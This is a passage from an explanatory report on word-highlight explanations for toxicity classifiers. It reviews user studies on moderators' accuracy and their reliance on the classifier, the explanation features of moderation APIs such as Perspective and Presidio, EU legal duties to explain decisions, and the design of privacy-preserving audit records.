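| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant, although the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points. Highlights saved about two seconds per comment compared with the prediction alone, but this only cancelled the time the prediction had added.

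When people saw highlights without a prediction, they underestimated toxicity more often and overestimated it less often, probably because they focused on the coloured words and overlooked the rest. A moderation team that already misses too much abuse could therefore do worse with highlights.

The full highlights came from a select-then-predict model, so the prediction depended on the highlighted text. The keywords came from a separate, much simpler classifier, yet people did about equally well with keywords as with full highlights. This is only weak evidence that faithfulness made no difference, because the classifier rated about half the comments non-toxic, and those had little or no highlighting of either kind.

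### When following the advice is enough

Highlights look far more useful in Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018). In each condition, 80 crowd workers each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Without help they were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the classifier was right 87% of the time. Highlights alone helped only slightly. Showing the classifier's label raised accuracy to 61.9%, and adding a heat map of the ten words it weighted most heavily raised accuracy to 72.5%.

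Most of that second gain came from following the label more often. With the heat map, people agreed with the label on 78.7% of reviews. Someone who agreed at that rate without any idea which labels were right would score

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

or 71.2%, almost the same as the actual result. Lai and Tan also found no significant difference, with this heat map, between how often people followed correct labels and how often they followed wrong ones.

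Colouring random words also made people follow the label significantly more often than showing the label alone. They agreed with it on 73.4% of reviews, only about five points below the rate with the real heat map.

### What people read into the colours

Readers may misinterpret a heat map even when it is faithful. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences, with every word coloured at random. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

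Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, but other factors distorted them. Ratings rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and fell with sentence length. Emotional words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. People also gave higher ratings as the session went on. The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers, and again in English with 60 people and real integrated gradients scores. Only the word length distortion appeared in all three studies.

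One participant rated a red full stop at only 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. In the forum example, a moderator might dismiss a red "grimlock77" in the same way. Replacing colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length, but it wouldn't stop people from discounting reasons that seem absurd.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, also found that how important people think a word is depends on how the words beside it are marked. They question whether tools should display scores word by word. A tool that joins two insults into one span may therefore affect how readers judge both, even if the scores stay the same.

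### Seconds saved by professional moderators

The best evidence about speed comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), in which 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. They saw 800 with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tagged spans. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

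Tagged spans saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, which comes to about 18 minutes over 800 posts. The policy rule alone had no measurable effect on speed. Accuracy didn't change significantly with either kind of explanation, even on hateful posts that the researchers had paired with wrong explanations. With tagged spans, nine moderators became significantly faster, three became slower and 13 showed no clear change. All three who slowed down had seen the tagged spans first, so they may still have been getting used to the unfamiliar posts.

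However, people had written and checked the explanations, and only 10% of the posts came with deliberately wrong ones. The best available model for producing such tags reached an F1 score of only 53%. The experiment therefore measures how much time very good highlights can save. It doesn't test whether the tags were faithful to a classifier, because they described how the post broke the policy.

In *HoT* (2025), people checked a language model's answers to maths and reading questions. Highlights linking the answer to facts in the question also saved time here, cutting the average from 62 to 47 seconds. In both experiments, the highlights marked something the reader needed to find anyway.

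### Explanations written by language models

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared highlights with written reasons. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers whether short messages praised a student effectively. GPT-4 supplied a label, highlights and reasons, and the researchers arranged for its label to be right 80% of the time. Participants judged 20 messages in each condition. In the table, the tutors' result comes first and the crowd workers' second:

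| Help shown | Accuracy, in % | Seconds per message | Errors where GPT-4 was wrong, in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 / 71.4 | 6.7 / 7.2 | 51.6 / 53.6 |
| Label | 70.3 / 74.2 | 5.9 / 6.9 | 66.0 / 75.5 |
| Label and highlights | 70.7 / 76.2 | 11.1 / 12.6 | 65.4 / 79.2 |
| Label and reasons | 72.6 / 74.8 | 10.3 / 11.9 | 75.0 / 79.7 |
| All three | 72.9 / 76.8 | 11.9 / 12.1 | 71.8 / 83.9 |

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both took extra time. Written reasons made people more likely to follow GPT-4 whether it was right or wrong, while highlights had no significant effect in either case. Each condition contained only four wrong labels, so the last column is imprecise.

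The first row of that column shows that tutors got 51.6% of these messages wrong without any help, so the label raised the error rate by 14.4 percentage points, to 66.0%. Without an unaided group for comparison, researchers would blame the AI for mistakes that people make anyway.

Other experiments with language models have found similar effects on reliance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people predicted incomes or exam results from tables of facts shown beside GPT-4o's predictions. Adding a written explanation didn't change their accuracy, but they followed the model's prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among 308 people answering factual questions.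 They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

Written explanations can improve accuracy when a message is harmful but contains no obviously harmful word. In a study with over 450 crowd workers, *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of the stereotype a post implies. On hard-to-recognise toxic posts, explanations written by experts improved performance by 7.2%, and those written by GPT-3.5 improved it by 2.4%. Such explanations can help a moderator understand a post even though they do not describe why a classifier flagged it.

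People often prefer written explanations to highlights. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 people compared the two for reviews labeled real or fake, with highlights produced by layer-wise relevance propagation. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favor written text, the average was 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust. Ratings of understandability, satisfaction, trust and decision support were almost perfectly correlated, so they probably reflect one general preference.

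Naveed and colleagues told the language model to use cues that ordinary people look for in fake reviews, then to make the explanation convincing and trustworthy. They did not test whether the explanation was faithful or whether people made better decisions with it.

### How a plausible highlight protects a wrong flag

Suppose the forum classifier wrongly flags "I was an idiot, thanks for the fix" because grimlock77 wrote it. If the tool highlights the username, the moderator can see a reason to doubt the flag. If it highlights "idiot", the flag looks like a response to an insult, and a moderator in a hurry may uphold it.

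*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes how people can catch a wrong prediction by noticing that the features in its explanation make no sense. They lose this warning when a highlight is plausible but unfaithful.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, came close to testing this. They recruited 327 people and kept 286 valid responses, divided among nine combinations of classifier and highlight. The classifiers detected offensive tweets with an accuracy of 97%, 76% or 3%, and the highlights were faithful, random or absent. Participants judged 15 tweets alone, then again with the classifier's help. The researchers counted how often people abandoned a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one, and gave them a questionnaire about trust.

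The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did. Random highlights lowered trust in the 76% accurate classifier, but faithful ones didn't. Both kinds lowered trust in the 97% accurate classifier. Participants' reported trust also didn't match their behavior, so a questionnaire alone can't measure reliance.

Random highlights are usually implausible as well as unfaithful, so this experiment can't show what a convincing false highlight does. A better design would use a classifier with a planted fault, such as the username, and confirm by editing messages which flags the fault caused. Moderators would judge each post alone, then again with the flag and either no highlight, a faithful highlight or one on the most insulting word. These invented results show what to look for:

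| Highlight | Wrong flags upheld | Correct flags upheld | Accuracy if 90% of flags are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 80% | 79% |
| Faithful | 15% | 75% | 76% |
| Most insulting word | 50% | 90% | 86% |

The unfaithful highlight gives the best overall accuracy because most flags are correct, but it also leads moderators to uphold more than three times as many wrong flags as the faithful one does. This harm is visible only when results for correct and wrong flags are reported separately.

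Moderators should also be able to ask for a closer look. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people checking factual claims choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The experiment varies whether the verdict is right and how certain the AI is, so it can show whether an explanation discourages people from checking when they should.

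### Stand-ins for moderators

Most of these participants were crowd workers, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest they are imperfect substitutes for trained staff. When shown a label and highlights, crowd workers made more errors than tutors when GPT-4 was wrong (79.2% against 65.4%) and fewer when it was right (9.9% against 20.2%). A study of crowd workers alone could therefore overestimate how readily professionals follow a classifier.

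The tasks were also short, usually a few dozen texts in one session, so they can't show how people respond to a tool after months of seeing it make mistakes. Participants may also skip some of the explanations being tested. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that the vast majority of its participants didn't read every explanation in detail.

Accuracy is uncertain when moderators disagree about the correct answer. *The Gray Area* (2026) found that Reddit moderators made conflicting judgments in one in seven cases. An experiment with a single answer key would count some reasonable decisions as errors.

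### Contesting a flag

Few experiments measure whether an explanation helps someone challenge a decision. The closest evidence comes from people reporting illegal posts, who must also make a case in writing. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, gave 450 people in Germany a simulated feed with two illegal posts. Participants had to choose the law each post broke and explain their choice. One third worked without AI, one third saw a single suggested law with a reason, and one third saw arguments for and against several laws. The AI advice was right on one post and wrong on the other.

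| Outcome | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct law when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct law when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference in the first row is large, but the one in the second isn't significant. The interface with arguments also left out the recommendation, so it's unclear how much the arguments themselves helped.

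Two trained raters then scored the reasons participants had written. The detailed results show no reliable difference between any of the groups, although the paper's abstract implies that a single AI suggestion can make the reasons worse. Arguments for and against helped people choose the right law but did not reliably improve the reasons they wrote.

Reporting someone else's post differs from appealing a flag on one's own. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) describes earlier research in which explanations for removed posts helped guide users' later behaviour. But if a wrong flag leads a user to stop posting harmless messages, their behaviour has also changed, and the appeal process would have failed.

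An experiment on appeals could show users both correct and wrong flags. Some users would see only the rule, some a highlight, and some a tested edit, such as replacing "grimlock77" with another name, with the lower score that results. The researchers could then measure how many wrong flags users contest, how many of those appeals succeed, and how much time users spend contesting correct flags.

Audits need a different test because they look for patterns across many flags. The nearest example is the user study of faulty image classifiers by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues. A text version could give auditors thousands of flags each from a classifier with a planted fault and one without it. Researchers would need to count false alarms as well as correct detections, since auditors using a tool that made them suspicious of every classifier would report the planted fault too.

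## Highlights in deployed services and in the law

An experimenter can show people any highlight, but users and auditors of a deployed service have to work with what it returns. Services differ widely in this, as one tool returns the exact search pattern behind a match and another returns no positions in the text.

### Span scores in Perspective API

In its specification of Perspective API, Google describes the request setting spanAnnotations as advisory, meaning that the service returns span scores only if the model can score parts of a comment. For each attribute, such as toxicity or insult, the response can contain a list of span scores beside the summary score for the whole comment. Each span has a begin and an end position, counted in UTF-16 units. According to Google's *Class SpanScore*, the score applies to the full text if the positions are missing.

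The specification doesn't set the length of a span, and there is little evidence of how long spans are in practice. GateNLP's *Perspective Annotator*, a program that sends documents to the service, uses its own sentence splitter to prepare for sentence-level scores, which suggests that its developers didn't rely on Perspective's spans for this. If a span is a sentence, "You idiot, you moron." gets one span, [0, 21), which gives no more information than the summary score.

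The meaning of a span score is also unclear. Google defines it as a score for a stretch of text, which differs from that stretch's contribution to the summary score. If the model scores each span by itself, the result resembles a sufficiency test. "You idiot" could then score high even though deleting it from the toy message would hardly change the summary score.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) notes a further limit that the published documentation omits. The service scores only the first 501 characters of a text. An insult after that point can't have affected the score, but a moderator who reads the whole comment beside a high score has no way of knowing this.

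### When the classifier changes or disappears

Google retrained Perspective's models without giving users a changelog or a way to keep using an older version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) compared published scores with scores from a later version on *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of text openings that researchers use to provoke toxic output from language models. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 the other way. As Hartmann and colleagues note, this cut the number of prompts labeled toxic by 49%, and the new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark.

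Silent updates can also invalidate a deletion test, which compares two scores that must come from the same classifier. Suppose a message scores 0.93 on Monday and the service updates its model overnight. On Tuesday an auditor masks a word and gets 0.40. The word appears to account for 0.53 of the score, but if the full message would now score only 0.45, the true difference is 0.05. Perspective's response has no field for the model version, so the auditor could not detect the mistake from the two results. The auditor can reduce the risk by scoring the original and edited texts together, then scoring the original again at the end.

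Perspective's shutdown is a bigger problem. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective and have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can look up old scores in this archive, but they can't get a score for an edited copy of a text. After the shutdown, nobody outside Google will be able to find out why Perspective flagged a comment by editing it, unless someone has already scored the edited versions.

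Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines. The model weights would be the most valuable for tracing flags, because anyone could then repeat the tests.

### Presidio's record of the rule

Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data, can keep a much better record. Microsoft's *The Presidio-analyzer decision process* includes a sample log for a message that contains a person's name, a card number after the words "my Credit card is",  and a phone number. These are its main entries:

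| Type of data | Span | Recogniser | First score | Final score | Supporting word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | [44, 63) | search pattern | 0.30 | 1.00 | "credit" |
| Name | [11, 23) | spaCy model | 0.85 | 0.85 | none |
| Phone number | [78, 89) | search pattern | 0.50 | 0.85 | "phone" |

For the card and phone numbers, the log contains the search pattern itself, so anyone can run it on the message and confirm that it matches those characters. For the name, the log records only that spaCy, a library of trained language-processing models, identified a person. It doesn't show which words led to that identification.

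The record for the card number is also ambiguous. The log lists the whole increase of 0.70 as an improvement from context, with "credit" as the supporting word, but validation may have caused some or all of it. The phone number gained only 0.35 from its supporting word, and the card number, unlike the phone number, also passed a validation step. That step probably applied the check-digit formula for card numbers, which this number satisfies. Running Presidio again with neutral words in place of "Credit card" would show how much the context contributed.

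Microsoft warns that these records explain why Presidio detected something, but not why it missed something. They are off by default, so an operator must switch on the log or request the explanation with each result. The sample log names each recogniser but omits its version. Microsoft's design gives every recogniser a version number, so a careful operator would store that too.

### Positions without reasons, scores without positions

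Amazon's cloud service Bedrock includes a check for sensitive information in messages. AWS's *GuardrailChecksSensitiveInformationResultEntry* lists a start offset, an end offset and a confidence score for each item found. It also lists the number of the content block that contains the item, because a message can have several blocks and the offsets apply within one block. A program that ignored this number could highlight text in the wrong block. As with Privacy Filter, the words that led to the detection may lie outside the span.

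The results can also be incomplete. AWS's *GuardrailChecksSensitiveInformationResult* describes a marker that indicates when the check found more items than it can return. If a review page ignores this marker, the omitted items will look like harmless text.

OpenAI suggests using the results of its moderation service for audit trails and human review, although the results don't include positions within the text. A customer who wants highlights has to create them, for example with leave-one-out masking. The service is free, so the main constraints are time and the request limit.

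Hartmann and colleagues criticise this service for offering a single name, omni-moderation-latest, under which the model may change. The criticism is fair for the name customers usually choose, but OpenAI's *Moderations* also lists a dated name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. An auditor should request the dated version and record its name. This works only while OpenAI keeps that version available and unchanged.

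When a customer requests moderation together with a generated answer, the moderation step can fail and return an error instead of scores. The customer has to log these errors separately from passed messages, or an auditor who counts flags will treat unchecked messages as safe.

### What European Union law requires

Three European Union laws require organisations to explain some of the decisions that involve a text classifier. None of them requires a text span.

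| Law | Decisions covered | What the person must receive |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Restrictions that hosting services impose on users' content or accounts | A statement of reasons |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, on request |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with such effects that rely on certain high-risk AI systems | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request |

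The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the law closest to ordinary moderation. When a hosting service removes, hides or demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms, Article 17 generally requires the service to give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts and circumstances behind the decision, cite the legal or contractual rule, and explain why the content breaks it. It must also describe any use of automated means and the ways to appeal. The information must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, so that the user can appeal effectively.

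A service can probably meet this standard without a highlight if the post is a short insult. But a user probably could not contest a decision about a 2,000-word post without knowing which passage broke the rule. The service could solve this by quoting the passage. The quotation would support the policy claim that these words break the rule, but a moderator could choose it without knowing what the classifier relied on.

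In the forum example, the service could tell grimlock77 that "what an idiot" breaks the rule against personal attacks and that an automated system hid the post. That would explain the rule correctly, even though the username caused the flag. The user could argue that the username was among the facts behind the decision and belonged in the statement. Article 17 doesn't settle how much of the classifier's workings those facts include.

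Online platforms, except the smallest companies, must also send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. The database records the type of restriction, the rule applied, the category of content and a description of the facts. Separate fields show whether the platform used automation to detect the content and to make the decision. The database has no field for a classifier score or the position of the flagged text, and platforms must leave out personal data. Researchers can therefore use it to study how often platforms report automated decisions, but not to check why a classifier flagged a post.

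The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closer to requiring a causal explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the right to meaningful information in Article 15(1)(h). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, but the information she later received from the assessment company indicated that her credit standing was very good. This explanation contradicted the decision, which is an extreme case of unfaithfulness, and the Austrian court asked whether she had a right to check the explanation.

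The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful. The Court also required it to be concise and intelligible, and ruled that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. A list of attribution scores for every token might well fail for the same reason.

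*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the judgment, suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This suggestion fits text classifiers particularly well. For grimlock77, it would mean reporting how far the score falls without the username. If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

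This right may not cover many moderation decisions. It is certain to apply only when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Hiding one forum comment probably doesn't qualify, while closing an account on which someone's income depends might. The rule on fully automated decisions also doesn't apply if a human reviewer makes a real decision. Proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

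Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer, the organisation using an AI system, takes on the basis of output from a high-risk system, even if the decision isn't fully automated. It applies to most of the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. The list doesn't include ordinary moderation of public comments, but it could include a classifier that an employer uses to evaluate the behaviour of staff from their messages. An employee dismissed partly because of that classifier's flags might then have a right to an explanation.

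The formal application date of Article 86 remains 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that provisions apply from that date if they are not already in force and the amendments do not postpone them. The amending regulation, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), postpones the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter and is not among the postponed provisions.

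But Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could therefore argue that Article 86 has no practical effect until December 2027. The amendments also largely exempt systems in use before that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Until a court or regulator clarifies how these provisions fit together, an employee who relies on Article 86 can't be sure of getting an explanation.

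### A minimal audit record

Since none of these laws specifies a format for highlights, a service has to decide what evidence to keep. For the flagged post "grimlock77: what an idiot", a small record could look like this, with invented version names:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Text hash | keyed hash of the exact input |
| Classifier version | forum-toxicity 3.2 |
| Policy version | personal attacks, 1 September 2026 |
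| Score | 0.93 |
| Threshold | 0.50 |
| Method and baseline | leave-one-out, with the word deleted |
| Results | without the username: 0.20; without "idiot": 0.91 |
| Highlight | [0, 10) |
| Unit | code points, end position excluded |

A hash is a short code computed from a text. Changing even one character gives a different code, so if grimlock77 submits the post again during an appeal, the service can verify that it is the text the classifier read. The hash must cover the whole input, including the name in front of the comment. If the service stored only the comment, the span [0, 10) would highlight "what an id" instead of the name.

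The classifier version identifies the program an auditor needs to repeat a test, so it should also cover the tokenizer and any cleaning of the text. The policy version lets a reviewer judge the post by the rules in force when the service hid it. A forum can change its rules and retrain its classifier independently.

The score and threshold show how close the decision was and whether an edit would have reversed it. At a threshold of 0.50, only deleting the username removes the flag. At 0.92, deleting "idiot" also removes it, even though the classifier and its scores are the same.

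An auditor needs the method and baseline to reproduce the results. "The name was removed" is too vague, because replacing the username with that of another banned account might leave the score high. The results also belong in the record, because nobody could tell from the highlight [0, 10) alone whether the username was responsible for most of the score or ranked only slightly above "idiot".

The offsets identify the highlighted text, and their unit prevents another program from shifting it.

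A service that relies on an outside vendor should run the edits when the flag appears, because the same classifier may not be available later. Testing every word of every flagged message may be too much. A service with a million flags a day and 30 tokens per message would need 31 million calls a day. It could instead test only the highlighted span in each message, which takes one extra call, and test every word for a random sample. A service that runs its own classifier can also keep old versions and do the full test only when someone appeals.

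### Keeping evidence without keeping the text

The most useful record for an auditor would include the original message, but flagged messages often contain information that a service should avoid copying. Presidio's sample log, for example, lists not only the offsets but also the name and the pieces of the card and phone numbers in plain text. A company that turned on this log to document how it protects personal data would create another place from which the data could leak.

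Sending text to an outside classifier can create further copies of it. According to Google's specification, Perspective may store submitted comments for debugging unless the customer sets the doNotStore option.

A plain hash offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can hash guesses until one matches. Suppose a message consists only of a 16-digit card number. An attacker who knows the first six digits, which identify the issuer, and can calculate the final check digit has only nine digits to guess. An ordinary computer can hash all billion possibilities in minutes. Short insults are even easier to guess. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret, so that only someone with the secret can test a guess. The service still has the secret and can link the record to a person, so it should treat the record as personal data.

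Hashing also limits the audit, because nobody can rerun a classifier on a hash. One compromise is to store the encrypted message separately, with restricted access, for as long as the user can appeal. The DSA requires online platforms, except the smallest companies, to accept complaints for at least six months after a decision. When the appeal period ends, the service can delete the message and keep the rest of the record. If the user has kept a copy, the hash will still confirm that it is genuine.

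Hartmann and colleagues made a similar choice for their archive of Perspective scores. They published scores and record identifiers without the texts, which people can retrieve from the original datasets. This respects those datasets' access rules, but some social media posts may no longer be available, and nobody can match their scores to the text.

Deleting messages affects audits of many decisions more than it affects a single appeal. An auditor who wants to know whether the forum classifier penalises certain usernames needs the texts of thousands of flagged posts, including posts by people who never appealed. The forum could keep a small random sample of messages for longer, with stricter access. It could also let the auditor run tests on the forum's computers and take away only the totals. Invented names are better than real ones for tests that replace a username, because a log of the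 results would otherwise link other users to abuse they didn't write.
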